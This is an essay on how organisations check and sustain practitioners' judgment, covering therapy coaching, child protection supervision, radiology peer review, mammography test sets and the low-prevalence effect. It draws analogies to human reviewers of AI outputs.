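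A clinic can also require further coaching only for staff who need it. *Testing a Motivational Interviewing Implementation Intervention in Adolescent HIV Clinics* describes a scheme where all staff have two coaching sessions after a workshop and then take a skills test every quarter. Coaching becomes mandatory for anyone who scores below an intermediate level and is optional for the rest. The same rule would suit AI reviewers, with planted cases as the quarterly test. It would not depend on reviewers noticing their own decline.

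### Discussing cases in a group

Group consultation lets one expert help several therapists at once. The calls that Beidas and colleagues organised lasted 53 minutes on average, with about eight therapists taking part and fewer than three cases discussed. If the therapists took equal turns, someone who attended eight calls would have presented about three cases and heard nearly twenty of other therapists' cases. It is unknown whether therapists learn as much from hearing those cases as from an hour alone with the consultant, and Beidas and colleagues list the choice between group and individual consultation as a question for further research.

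Balint groups, which the psychoanalyst Michael Balint began with general practitioners in London in the 1950s, have a different purpose. A doctor describes a troubling patient from memory, and the others discuss what may be happening between doctor and patient. The leader doesn't rule on whether the diagnosis was right. Research on these groups has mostly measured burnout, job satisfaction and doctors' own ratings of their empathy. Improving these is a good reason to hold the groups, and exhausted doctors probably do judge worse, but a fall in burnout is not evidence that diagnoses have become more accurate.

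In dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who harm themselves, therapists meet regularly in consultation teams to support one another in stressful work and to keep one another to the method. *Dialectical Behaviour Therapy for the Treatment of Emotion Dysregulation and Trauma Symptoms* describes a small programme for teenagers in which a recognised trainer rated ten randomly chosen recordings for adherence to the method. The average was 4.0 out of 5. The trainer co-wrote the study, and it had no comparison group of therapists without a team, so the rating can't show that the meetings kept adherence up.

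Group members' judgment can also drift in the same direction. A group of AI reviewers could guard against this by starting meetings with a planted case whose answer the leader already knows. Each member would write down a verdict and a level of confidence before the discussion, and the leader would reveal the answer only afterwards. Over some months, comparing those notes with members' views after discussion would show whether talking had moved people towards the right answer or just towards the most senior member's view.

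### Machines that score the practitioner

The labour of scoring is the main obstacle to good follow-up. Three passes through 20 minutes of tape take a scorer at least an hour. In Miller and colleagues' trial, the later feedback reports usually arrived four to six weeks after the tape. Schwalbe and colleagues consider recording and coding too expensive for many agencies to sustain and call for new methods.

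Researchers have since trained software to transcribe sessions and assign many of the same codes. A practitioner could get a report on every session the same evening. That would remove two of the trials' worst weaknesses, slow feedback and reliance on the one session the practitioner chose to send.

It would also mean that an AI system judges the practitioner. Software that learns from human scores has reliable examples to learn from when people score consistently, as they do when counting open questions. But two trained scorers agreed at only 0.51 on complex reflections, so close agreement between the software and either scorer would prove little. Practitioners will also learn what raises their scores. If the software counts reflections, they will make more of them, even when the client has said nothing worth reflecting.

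The danger is more direct for people who review AI outputs, because the model grading them may make the same errors they are supposed to catch. Suppose one model drafts replies to patients and a similar model grades the physician's corrections. If both models make the same error about a drug, the grader will mark the physician down for fixing it, and a physician who trusts the grades will learn to leave it in. The old remedy for scorers would still work. An expert who has not seen the model's grades could regrade a random fifth of the corrections against the medical evidence, and the clinic could use the disagreements to correct the grader before using its grades as feedback for the physician.

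## Supervision of child protection social workers under caseload pressure

Researchers paid for most of the coaching and consultation that helped therapists keep their skills, and the coaches rarely had to manage anyone. In English child protection, the supervisor who is supposed to help a social worker think about a family is usually also the line manager, and has to make sure visits take place and forms go in on time. When there are too many families, the supervisor has to decide which of these jobs to neglect.

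Most child protection social workers in England work for local authorities, the councils that run children's services. They visit families after someone has raised a concern, assess the danger to the child and help decide what to do. As Gregory explains in *Supervision as a Dispersed Practice* (2024), an experienced worker should have at least an hour and a half of supervision every month, and a newly qualified one more often. In other northern European countries, the supervisor typically comes from outside the organisation and concentrates on clinical questions. Ofsted, the inspectorate for English children's services, visits each authority at least every three years and reads its supervision records.

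A good argument for combining the two roles is that a line manager can act on what comes up in supervision, for example by taking a distressing case off a struggling worker. An outside consultant can't do that. But combining the roles can make workers less candid. One of Gregory's interviewees worried that expressing feelings in supervision would "be used against you".

Wilkins and Antonopoulou (2019), in *What does supervision help with?*, surveyed 315 UK social workers, of whom nearly 90 percent had a line manager as their main supervisor. Asked what supervision helped with, 77 percent chose management oversight and 64 percent chose keeping to timescales. Only 27 percent chose analysis and reflection, and 19 percent chose the quality of their work with families. Four people said supervision helped most with the quality of that work. The survey recruited respondents through a notice on a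 trade website, so they may have been unhappier than most social workers, but recordings of supervision suggest their description was fair.

### Thirty-four recorded discussions

In *What happens in child and family social work supervision?*, Wilkins, Forrester and Grant (2017) analysed 34 case discussions that managers in an inner London authority had recorded in late 2015. Inspectors had rated the authority "good". Eleven of the service's twelve managers took part. Their sessions lasted 73 minutes on average and covered about three families, at around 20 minutes each.

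Nearly all the discussions followed the same pattern. The social worker gave a long account of recent events, which the researchers call a "verbal deluge". The manager then picked out a problem and offered a solution, usually a meeting, a visit or some paperwork. In one discussion, the worker had only been able to speak to a boy through a locked bathroom door. The manager said the important thing was to hold a meeting about the family as soon as possible, and neither asked why the boy wouldn't talk.

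In another case, a mother in hospital had told the worker that the children's father shouted around them, used drugs and had emptied her bank account. The children had not seen her for two weeks. The manager and the worker spent their discussion on whether the father needed £60 or £80 in food vouchers. The children did need to eat, but nobody returned to the mother's other concerns.

Workers often named a risk, such as a parent's drug use or depression, without discussing it in detail. None of the discussions covered how a child experienced a parent's drug use. Managers usually began a session by asking how the worker was, but only one of the 34 discussions connected the worker's emotional reaction with what was happening in the family.

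These managers knew what they were leaving out. In workshops, they said that good supervision should focus on the child, include reflection and analysis, provide emotional support and help workers think about their practice. They also skillfully discussed a session that the researchers played them from another authority, though none of them had ever heard another manager supervise someone else before. Only one had been trained to supervise, and the managers said they mostly copied the way they had been supervised themselves.

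Overwork does not fully explain this either. The managers complained of a lack of time, but the service had stable, experienced staff and a good ratio of supervisors to workers. Twenty minutes is also long enough to ask why a boy has locked himself in the bathroom. Wilkins, Forrester and Grant suggest that this kind of discussion lets managers show inspectors that they know their cases, and gives workers a next step in a frightening situation. Workers in the authority rated their supervision as helpful in a staff survey.

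The study covers only one authority, and managers may have chosen which sessions to record. But if so, they presumably chose their better ones, and none of them thought supervision there was unusual.

### More families in the same hour

A higher caseload makes this harder to change. A 2017 government estimate put the average caseload in England at about 16, a figure many practitioners derided. If a manager covers all 16 cases in a 90-minute session, each gets less than six minutes. Giving each the 20 minutes typical of the London recordings would take 5 hours and 20 minutes per worker, or 32 hours a month for a team of six. A manager can instead discuss three families in depth at each monthly session, but then each family comes up only about twice a year.

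For *Supervision in child protection* (2021), Beddoe, Ferguson and colleagues spent 15 months in two English social work offices and observed 54 formal supervision sessions. In the larger office, where 60 social workers shared desks, managers tried to go through every case. A session with one worker, who was responsible for 26 children in 17 cases, lasted 2 hours and 40 minutes, or about nine minutes per case if they discussed them all. Another worker, who had 28 cases, described coming out of five hours of supervision with 50 new things to do.

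The managers typed as they went, and the order of cases on the computer largely determined the conversation. Workers reported that one manager had skipped the part about their well-being because there were too many cases. Another manager estimated that a properly reflective discussion of every case would take at least two or three days per worker. For a team of six, that would be 12 to 18 working days a month.

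Some supervision time went on writing the record. The same manager said that supervision meant writing "things for the sake of writing things" when nothing had changed in a family, and that one entry could have been written without the worker in the room. An earlier audit had criticised the office for irregular supervision, and managers were under pressure to show that it now took place.

The audit's concern was reasonable. After Peter Connelly, the London toddler known as Baby P, died in 2007, an official review found that supervision for one of the social workers had been "ad hoc, inconsistent, and often cancelled" (quoted in Pitt, Addis and Wilkins, *What is supervision?*, 2022). The review recommended regular sessions as well as help when a worker needs it, but warned that supervision would not improve practice unless the manager had the necessary knowledge and skill. An inspector can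 learn from counting sessions that a manager keeps cancelling them, but not whether the sessions that do take place have become dictation.

Reviews of children's deaths can't show how much difference poor supervision of social workers makes. They often find that supervision was inadequate, but nobody carries out a similar review of cases in which supervision was just as bad and no child died.

Heavy workloads also change what managers ask. Wilkins, Forrester and Grant distinguish questions about what a worker will do and when from questions about how to do it and why. A manager at the smaller office in Beddoe and colleagues' study believed strongly in giving workers time to think, but admitted to concentrating on risk management when busy. Pitt and colleagues interviewed 56 social workers and 10 supervisors in one authority, and both groups blamed high workloads for the lack of reflection.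 One worker had more than 20 cases. Another, whose team was three people short, thought that with fewer cases the manager would have time to ask what they needed to do better.

Many of the workers Pitt and colleagues interviewed were nevertheless grateful for the checking, which helped them meet deadlines and stopped cases from drifting without a purpose. A worker with 20 families may well benefit more from a manager who notices a missed visit than from a long conversation about one family. But a manager who only checks tasks will not find out whether the worker has misunderstood what is happening in the home.

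*Reflective supervision is lacking, review finds* (Professional Social Work, 2023) describes a rapid review by the Social Workers Union and three universities. The review found reflective supervision across the UK lacking "in both quality and quantity", and in some cases supervision did not take place at all. The union's general secretary said members commonly reported that most supervision was irregular and amounted to case management.

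### How much of this caseload explains

Most of the evidence that caseload is responsible comes from workers' and managers' accounts of their own situation. They can report what they ran out of time for more reliably than what they would have done with more time. The London managers had better conditions than most and still asked few questions about how or why.

The comparison between Beddoe and colleagues' two offices also doesn't isolate the effect of caseload. Supervision was more reflective in the smaller office, where about five people shared a room with their manager, but caseloads were high there too. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the office layout, which let workers raise a problem when it occurred instead of saving it for a monthly session. Over the 15 months, 42 social workers left the larger office and five left the smaller one. These counts are not adjusted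 for office size, and high caseloads may be both a cause and a result of departures, because the people who stay usually inherit the cases of those who leave.

Wilkins and Antonopoulou's survey comes closer to measuring the effect of time. Workers who had supervision more often than monthly rated it as more helpful in every respect the survey covered, including decision-making, analysis and emotional support. Workers also rated sessions of 90 minutes to two hours higher than sessions of under an hour, but longer sessions brought no clear further benefit. This supports shorter, more frequent meetings over very long ones. However, newly qualified workers had more frequent supervision, and they may also have found any supervision more useful because they had more to learn.

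To measure the effect of caseload directly, researchers would have to record supervision in the same teams before and after their caseloads changed. Until then, the most plausible interpretation is that caseload limits the time available for supervision and accountability determines how managers use it, because missed visits appear on a report within days and unasked questions are not recorded.

### Supervision and the next home visit

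Bostock, Patrizo and colleagues (2019), in *What is the impact of supervision on direct practice with families?*, tested whether social workers who receive better supervision do better work in families' homes. They studied five English authorities that were introducing systemic supervision, in which a small team discusses families together, considers how the relationships within a family sustain its problems, and plans what to say at the next visit. The teams met weekly for one and a half to four hours, far more supervision time than most English social workers get.

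The researchers observed 14 group supervision sessions and rated each as non-systemic, showing "green shoots" of the systemic approach, or fully systemic. They then recorded 18 home visits by workers who had attended. Coders scored the workers' skills from 1 to 5, including relationship-building (empathy, collaboration and respect for the parent's choices) and use of authority (purpose, clarity about concerns and focus on the child). Nobody matched the visits to the supervision sessions until the scoring was complete.

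| Supervision session | Home visits | Overall skill | Relationship-building | Use of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-systemic | 5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| "Green shoots" | 5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Fully systemic | 8 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The quality of supervision correlated strongly with overall skill, at 0.64. With 18 visits, though, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.85, so the true relationship could be modest.

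The study also can't show that the supervision produced the skill. Workers who are curious and tactful with parents probably contribute more to group discussions, so good workers may produce good supervision. Bostock and colleagues also point out that both the supervision and the skill may be better where workloads are manageable and team leaders are committed. In that case, a service that copied the format of the meetings but left the workload unchanged could gain little.

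The presence of a clinician, usually a trained family therapist, further complicates the comparison. All five fully systemic sessions had one, and none of the four non-systemic sessions did. Workers whose session included a clinician scored 3.5 for overall skill and the others scored 2.2, a gap as large as the one between the best and worst kinds of supervision in the table. The clinician may have improved the discussion, or teams with a clinician may have differed in other ways, such as having more money or training. The study is too small to separate these explanations.

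Wilkins, Lynch and Antonopoulou (2018), in *A golden thread?*, carried out a similar study in one authority in south-east England, with 22 group discussions, 21 family visits and interviews with parents. They scored five features of each discussion. Support for practice, in which the group worked out what the social worker would do next, why, and how, stood out. In one session, a worker wanted to understand a father's own childhood but had not thought of a specific question, and the supervisor suggested asking how his parents had shown affection.

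Workers who took part in such discussions scored higher for overall skill and use of authority on their visits, and parents were more likely to share their goals. The differences in parents' engagement and in how they rated their lives were not statistically significant, although the summary of findings lists engagement among the benefits. The comparison of skills used about 17 pairs of discussions and visits. Five features of supervision and at least three skill scores also gave 15 or more chances to find an association. The researchers say their findings are best considered a series of case studies.

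Both studies found an association between practical discussion and better visits, but the skills involved differed. Bostock and colleagues found the stronger association with relationship-building, whereas Wilkins, Lynch and Antonopoulou found a significant association only with the use of authority. Results from samples this small often differ by chance, so a manager can't predict much from either pattern.

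Wilkins, Lynch and Antonopoulou describe an older experiment that changed how social workers were supervised. Harkness and Hensley reported it in 1991, and it involved four social workers in adult mental health and 161 of their clients. For eight weeks, the workers had two hours of supervision a week that mixed administration, training and advice on cases. For the next eight weeks, the supervisor asked mainly about the client's view: what the client wanted help with, how the worker was helping, and whether the client agreed that it was working. Clients' satisfaction with their progress towards their goals rose by 10 percent, with the worker's helpfulness by 20 percent, and with the partnership by 30 percent.

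The result suggests that changing the questions can help even when supervision takes no longer. But all four workers changed at the same time, so part of the improvement may have come from clients getting to know their worker better. Two hours of supervision a week is also several times what an English social worker normally gets. Wilkins, Lynch and Antonopoulou know of no one who has repeated the experiment.

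### When workers rate their supervisors

Recording sessions is laborious, so organisations usually ask workers what they think of their supervision. Wilkins, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Quality of Social Work Supervision in UK Children's Services*, compared such ratings with independent observation. Twelve supervisors each had up to 20 minutes with an actor playing an anxious, newly qualified social worker who was about to visit a mother and didn't know what to say. The mother had reported that her former partner had come to the house drunk, tried to take their baby and assaulted her. Researchers scored the recordings for clarity about risk, focus on the child and support for practice. Separately, 19 social workers rated the same supervisors on the same three qualities.

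The social workers gave high ratings on average, and the researchers gave modest ones. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.43 for clarity about risk, 0.08 for focus on the child and −0.20 for support for practice, and none of these differed significantly from zero. The social workers' three ratings correlated at around 0.8 with one another, so the social workers may have been rating how much they liked the supervisor overall rather than three separate skills.

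This doesn't prove that the social workers were wrong. They had months or years of experience with their supervisors, while the researchers heard one artificial conversation with a stranger, which many supervisors ended early. Only 35 percent of the social workers returned the questionnaire, and in such small teams some may have feared that their supervisor would recognise their answers. The sample is also too small to rule out a fairly strong relationship for clarity about risk. Still, the result is another reason not to rely on satisfaction surveys alone, since workers can like a supervisor who rarely asks them difficult questions.

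### Whether reflective supervision has a future

Perhaps it is a mistake to expect reflection from managers who have so little time. In *Does reflective supervision have a future*, Wilkins (2017) argues that reflective supervision has no future in local authority social work with children and families, for three reasons. Nobody has clearly defined it, and there is little evidence that it improves the service for families. Most social workers in local authorities also don't receive it, and many never have.

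Wilkins adds that one manager can't be expected to meet every need of five or six workers with more than a hundred families between them. Demanding this makes a fault in the system look like a failing of individual managers. Wilkins would have the line manager check the work, while peer groups, clinical supervisors, counsellors and coaches who observe visits provide other kinds of support. Lower caseloads would also give workers more time to think for themselves.

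The lack of a definition is the easiest of these objections to meet. A year later, Wilkins and two colleagues showed that observers could score whether a discussion settled what the worker would do, why and how. The rarity of reflective supervision is a weak argument against it, since a rare practice can still be valuable. The lack of evidence is the serious problem, and the small studies of home visits only partly answer it. But this objection applies equally to most of the alternatives Wilkins proposes.

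Gregory found that formal supervision in four English teams was mostly about tasks, but that workers did much of their reflecting elsewhere, with colleagues at the next desk or with a manager who asked how a visit had gone. Pitt and colleagues report that workers who said they never had time to reflect also valued their supervisor for offering "a different perspective", which is arguably a form of reflection.

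Gregory concludes that informal talk should add to reflection in formal supervision, not replace it, and that inspectors should look beyond the written record. Some reflection is worth keeping in scheduled meetings because informal help rarely reaches a worker who has misread a family without realising it. Self-report in psychotherapy has the same weakness.

One of the workers Pitt and colleagues interviewed suggested splitting supervision in two, with someone outside the team providing the reflective part. Other countries already do something similar, and the split would keep checklists from crowding out reflection. It would also cost money, and an outside supervisor who hears that a child is in danger, unlike a line manager, can't reassign the worker's other cases. Only nine survey respondents had someone other than their line manager as their main one-to-one supervisor, too few to show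 whether the split works better.

### Forecasts as a test of judgment

All these studies measure conversations. Wilkins and several colleagues have also tried to measure the social workers' judgment itself, by asking them to put a percentage on future events, such as whether a parent will behave in a certain way or the authority will take a certain step. The researchers can then compare the forecasts with what happened. For each forecast, the Brier score is

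(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose a worker is right about 80 percent of the time. If they always say they are 80 percent sure, their average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If they say they are 95 percent sure, it rises to about 0.18, even though they are right just as often. The score therefore penalises overconfidence as well as error.

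*Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* (Wilkins and Benett, 2025) used this score to compare 581 social workers with ChatGPT on 12 anonymised referrals. ChatGPT did better than the average social worker on 11 of them, although the difference was not statistically significant. A split that uneven would be unlikely if the two were equally good, so the model may have had a small but consistent advantage. Models have improved greatly since the paper was submitted in July 2024. But forecasting from a written referral is the part of the job that best suits a language model, because neither the model nor the social worker can visit the home.

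In *A case study of long-term work with five families* (Wilkins and Meindl, 2025), two social workers made forecasts over eight months about families they were working with. The more experienced worker was 12 percent more accurate than chance, and the other was 6 percent less accurate than chance. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to assume that knowing a family is enough to make accurate forecasts about it.

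Experience is not a reliable guide to who forecasts well either. In *Can Social Workers Forecast Future Actions, Events, and Outcomes*, no personal or professional characteristic predicted forecasting accuracy. Three-quarters of those who beat chance on a first set of cases did so again on a second, but this would be little evidence of a stable skill if three-quarters of all participants beat chance the second time.

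Brief training may improve social workers' forecasts. In *Good judgement and social work decision-making*, Wilkins, Foster and colleagues (2020) gave social workers two pairs of case studies, with one of three short exercises, randomly assigned, in between. According to Cardiff University's *New research shows the potential for improving social work decision-making*, those who did an exercise in countering cognitive biases improved from a score equivalent to 25th best out of 100 to one equivalent to 10th best. The second pair of cases came straight after the exercise, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would last through a few months of ordinary work.

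Forecasting is only part of good social work, and some forecasts are about what the authority itself will do, so a worker can score well by predicting that colleagues will overreact. Still, a forecast can be checked without relying on the supervisor's opinion, unlike most of what managers now record.

### Early signs of decline

Before a child comes to harm, an organisation could look for signs that supervision is deteriorating. The table lists five that follow from the evidence, each with an innocent explanation that a manager should rule out first.

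| Sign | How to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Managers cancel or shorten sessions and are slow to rebook them | Compare the calendar with the agreed schedule | Holidays or illness |
| Each family gets fewer minutes, or goes months without a proper discussion | Note the length of each session and which families came up | Some cases are stable |
| Discussions produce tasks without reasons or methods | Have an outsider listen to a random sample for what, why and how | The next step is obvious |
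| Entries in the record barely change from month to month | Compare successive entries for the same family | Nothing has happened |
| Workers' forecasts become less accurate or more overconfident | Have workers put percentages on a few events they can check later | The cases have become harder |

The first two signs should appear soonest and be very easy to track. Forecasts take months to check, and each worker would need to make many of them before a change meant anything. Nobody has yet shown that any of the five signs predicts worse decisions about children, so a bad reading is a reason to investigate but not enough to judge the manager.

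Turning them into targets would be unwise. The larger office in Beddoe and colleagues' study shows what can happen when an organisation sets out to prove that supervision takes place. A check that involves listening to a few randomly chosen sessions is harder to satisfy with paperwork. Managers could start by listening to one another's sessions, which the London managers had never done.

An organisation that employs people to review AI outputs could track most of the same signs from its logs and calendars. It should check them most closely after the number of outputs per reviewer jumps, because supervisors are then likely to ask only whether the queue is clear and no longer ask why a reviewer approved a particular output.

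## Peer review and planted test cases among readers of images

A scan stays on file, so another radiologist (a doctor who interprets medical images) can read it again, whereas a social worker's supervisor can't go back to last month's home visit. Radiologists and the airport screeners who watch X-ray images of baggage also look through many items for the few with something wrong, which makes their work more like the review of AI outputs than therapy or social work is. Their judgment can be checked by having a colleague reread some of their finished work, giving everyone the same test, or slipping items with known answers into an ordinary day's work.

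### A score from a colleague

The American College of Radiology's *Understanding RADPEER* describes a peer review scheme for radiologists. When a radiologist reads a new scan and the patient has an earlier one of the same area, the radiologist scores the colleague's interpretation of the earlier scan on a standard scale. A score of 2 or more means disagreement, and a 3 or 4 means the disagreement is clinically significant. The review takes little extra time because the radiologist is already looking at the earlier images.

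Reviewers very rarely record disagreement. *Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program* reports that radiologists gave discrepant scores in 0.69 percent of 29,044 reviews and clinically significant discrepant scores in 0.42 percent. Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* describes a study by Itri and colleagues of ten radiologists in an abdominal imaging department. In a year of random peer review of nearly 1,700 cases, reviewers recorded 44 minor discrepancies and no major ones.

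Outside reviewers find far more significant errors. *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013) reports a rate of 3.5 percent, about eight times the 0.42 percent above, with individual radiologists ranging from under 1 to over 7 percent. At 3.5 percent, the abdominal department's cases would have contained about 60 significant errors. The figure comes from an organisation that runs external reviews and has some interest in reporting a higher rate, but it would have to be badly wrong to account for a difference this large.

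*A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* discusses why the internal rates are low. Some critics blame radiologists' reluctance to criticise colleagues. Another reason is that many routine scans are normal, and most disagreements concern something the first reader missed. Suppose readers miss one abnormality in ten and reviewers catch every miss. Reviewers will then disagree with 10 percent of readings in a research study where every scan is abnormal, but with only 1 percent in a clinic where one scan in ten is abnormal. This partly explains why blinded research studies find disagreement rates of up to 30 percent. It explains less of the gap between internal and external review, because both cover departments' everyday work.

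A survey described by Radiology Business supports the critics. About half the respondents said they feared being graded by their peers, 35 percent felt awkward evaluating senior colleagues, and 56 percent worried that lawyers could obtain the reviews in a malpractice case. Thirty-one percent said their practice underreported significant discrepancies. The format probably encourages leniency too, because the second radiologist knows the first one's conclusion before forming an opinion.

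Even honest scores depend heavily on who gives them. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 radiologists scored the same 25 disputed cases without knowing who had originally read them. Their agreement was "slight to fair", which usually means a kappa below about 0.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on ordinary, undisputed cases would be higher, but disputed cases are the ones that lead to further review of a radiologist.

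The scores are also a weak measure of any one radiologist's accuracy. At Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts, according to Radiology Today, colleagues scored two random cases a day for every radiologist. With 440 reviews over 220 working days and a rate of 0.42 percent, an average radiologist would receive about two significant discrepancies a year. A radiologist who made twice as many errors would average nearly four, but would still have an almost 30 percent chance of receiving two or fewer.

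### Sharing errors without scores

Many departments have moved to peer learning, in which radiologists submit cases involving errors and the group discusses the causes without scoring anyone. Permanente, a US medical group that adopted the method early, holds a one-hour conference every month and offers an online module. The main attraction is that people have less reason to hide mistakes. In a survey covered in Health Imaging's *Most radiologists have moved toward peer learning, but many want more standardization*, about 45 percent of radiologists were still dissatisfied with their peer review programme, and nearly all of those complained of too little learning.

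A department can't use peer learning to measure how many errors it makes, because people choose which ones to submit. Peer learning also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and in the 29,044 RADPEER reviews, 75 percent of disagreements concerned a missed diagnosis. A department that drops scoring therefore still has a reason to keep rereading some cases at random.

There is little evidence that either method makes radiologists more accurate. In the study of 29,044 reviews, 94 percent of radiologists thought peer review worthwhile and 78 percent valued the feedback, but social workers and nurses have also liked supervision that had no visible effect on their clients or patients. The Health Imaging report credits peer learning with better patient outcomes, though a survey of radiologists can't establish that. A direct test would be to randomly assign departments to one method or the other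 and have all their radiologists read the same difficult scans at the start and again a year later.

### Sixty cases, twice a year

Britain's breast screening programme already has sets of scans suitable for use as test cases. Its readers examine mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide which women to recall for further tests. All readers must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, which twice a year offers a set of 60 cases with known answers, including many difficult cancers, and sends each reader their results.

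An audit of real screening is much slower, because it can take several years to collect enough cases to judge a reader. *Look how far we have come* notes that in rich countries only about 8 to 15 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and that a missed cancer may not come to light until the next screening round, one to three years later.

The test picks up differences in skill. In an abstract for the *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2016*, Yan Chen compared 59 new readers with 726 more experienced ones on the same cases. The new readers recalled 73 percent of the women who needed it, and the experienced readers 86 percent. The abstract describes the new readers as worse at clearing healthy women too, but its percentages show them slightly better, at 85.9 against 83.6. Based on those figures, the new readers were less able to tell cancers from harmless tissue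 (a d' of about 1.7, against 2.1 for the experienced readers) and a little less willing to recall anyone.

Test scores correlate only weakly with performance on real patients. In *British Society of Breast Radiology* (2019), Chen and colleagues compared the test scores of 447 readers with three years of their real screening results. The correlation with cancer detection was 0.19, so test scores accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation between readers. The correlation is weak partly because chance affects the real results. At eight cancers per 1,000 mammograms, a reader who examines 15,000 in three years would find 120, but chance alone could easily raise or lower that total by 11. Still, the correlation is too weak to support a later abstract's claim that PERFORMS "accurately reflects" real-life performance. The test may help identify readers whose work needs closer review, but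 it is a poor basis for ranking the rest.

Test scores had no relationship with how often readers recalled real women (r = −0.06). That isn't surprising, because readers recall more than a third of the test cases, whereas readers in a Swedish screening trial recalled about 2 percent of women. A reader who knows that a test contains many cancers has good reason to be more suspicious than usual.

It is harder to say whether taking the tests makes people better readers. In October 2021, the scheme offered an optional set designed to reduce needless recalls. According to *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023), 317 readers who took it also completed the ordinary tests before and after. Their recall rate on those tests fell from 37.1 to 34.5 percent, and the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 83.3 to 88.0 percent. But the before and after tests used different cases, the readers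 had volunteered, and the abstract gives no results for readers who skipped the extra set. It also doesn't report whether the volunteers caught fewer cancers afterwards, so they may just have raised their threshold for recall.

*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* linked 41 readers' test results to changes in their real cancer detection around the year they first took part. Detection tended to improve more among readers who caught more cancers on the test (r = 0.69) and among those who wrongly recalled more healthy women (r = −0.53 with specificity, the share correctly cleared). A growing readiness to recall women, in tests and at work, would fit this pattern at least as well as a gain in skill.

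### Why people miss rare faults

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a tendency known as the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original finding by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that people in a search task missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of the images contained a target, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

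The effect also occurs in clinics. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 percent. A test set full of cancers can therefore make readers look considerably better than they are in their normal work.

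The prevalence effect also means that reviewers may catch a smaller share of an AI system's errors as the system improves. If faults fell from 500 to 10 in every 1,000 outputs and reviewers behaved like Wolfe's participants, they would miss 3 faults instead of 35, but the share they caught would fall from 93 to 70 percent.

When targets are rare, people in most experiments seem to become less willing to report one, but no worse at recognising one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised the threshold for reporting a target by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity did not change reliably. The largest shifts tended to come from small studies, so the average is probably too high. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices.

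Haste explains some of the misses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) showed that people respond faster when targets are rare and can often correct the resulting errors if given the chance. An "undo" button is easy to add and worth having. But Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that the chance to correct a response doesn't remove the effect in harder searches, and neither does forcing people to take longer.

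Feedback can worsen the problem. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in threshold when people learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Telling AI reviewers the result of each verdict could have the same effect.

### Planted targets in the laboratory

If people miss targets because they don't expect any, planting more of them should help. Wolfe and colleagues had people search 1,000 baggage images, 2 percent of which contained a weapon, and inserted ten blocks of 40 images, half of which contained one. People received feedback only in those blocks. As Chen and Howe describe, the usual rise in misses disappeared, but false alarms increased because the blocks had lowered people's threshold for reporting a weapon. Their ability to tell images with weapons from those without (d') stayed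 about the same.

Seeing banned objects more often may help airport screeners detect them later, when they are rare. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained US screeners searched five sets of images. Banned objects were common only in the fourth set, but detection remained better in the fifth. According to Chen and Howe, d', a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets, also rose in this experiment and in a similar one with people who screen cells for cervical cancer, though the benefit of a set with many targets wears off within a few dozen images.

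Chen and Howe compared two ways of using the same amount of labour. Either two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements, or one person searched each image and the pair used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target. The extra images raised both detection and false alarms but did little to change how well searchers told images with a target from those without, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The result is weak evidence about radiologists, because the participants were young adults looking for letters and fuzzy discs, and each experiment had only seven pairs of searchers.

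*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10 percent of the images contained a T. In some blocks, the researchers scattered 50 extra images with a T among 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback only on the extra images. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, and false alarms did not rise detectably.

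Becker and colleagues conclude that sensitivity improved, but false alarms were so rare that a change in threshold would have been hard to see. In a later experiment with eye tracking, detection rose from 68 to about 76 percent. If the false alarm rate had started at 1 percent, a lower threshold could have produced that gain while raising the rate only to about 1.8 percent. Few people would notice this increase in a laboratory, but it would nearly double needless searches at an airport.

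The benefit was also narrow. When students had to look for both T and O and the planted images contained only one of these letters, detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the target planted most often, which may explain this. Wolfe's group had found something similar with everyday objects. Frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but frequent water bottles did not help them find a gun.

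Real searches contain many kinds of target, some extremely rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of the mobile game Airport Scanner found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1 percent of bags, but only 27 percent of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15 percent. An organisation that repeatedly plants the same few AI errors may therefore train reviewers to find little else.

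### Fake weapons in real baggage

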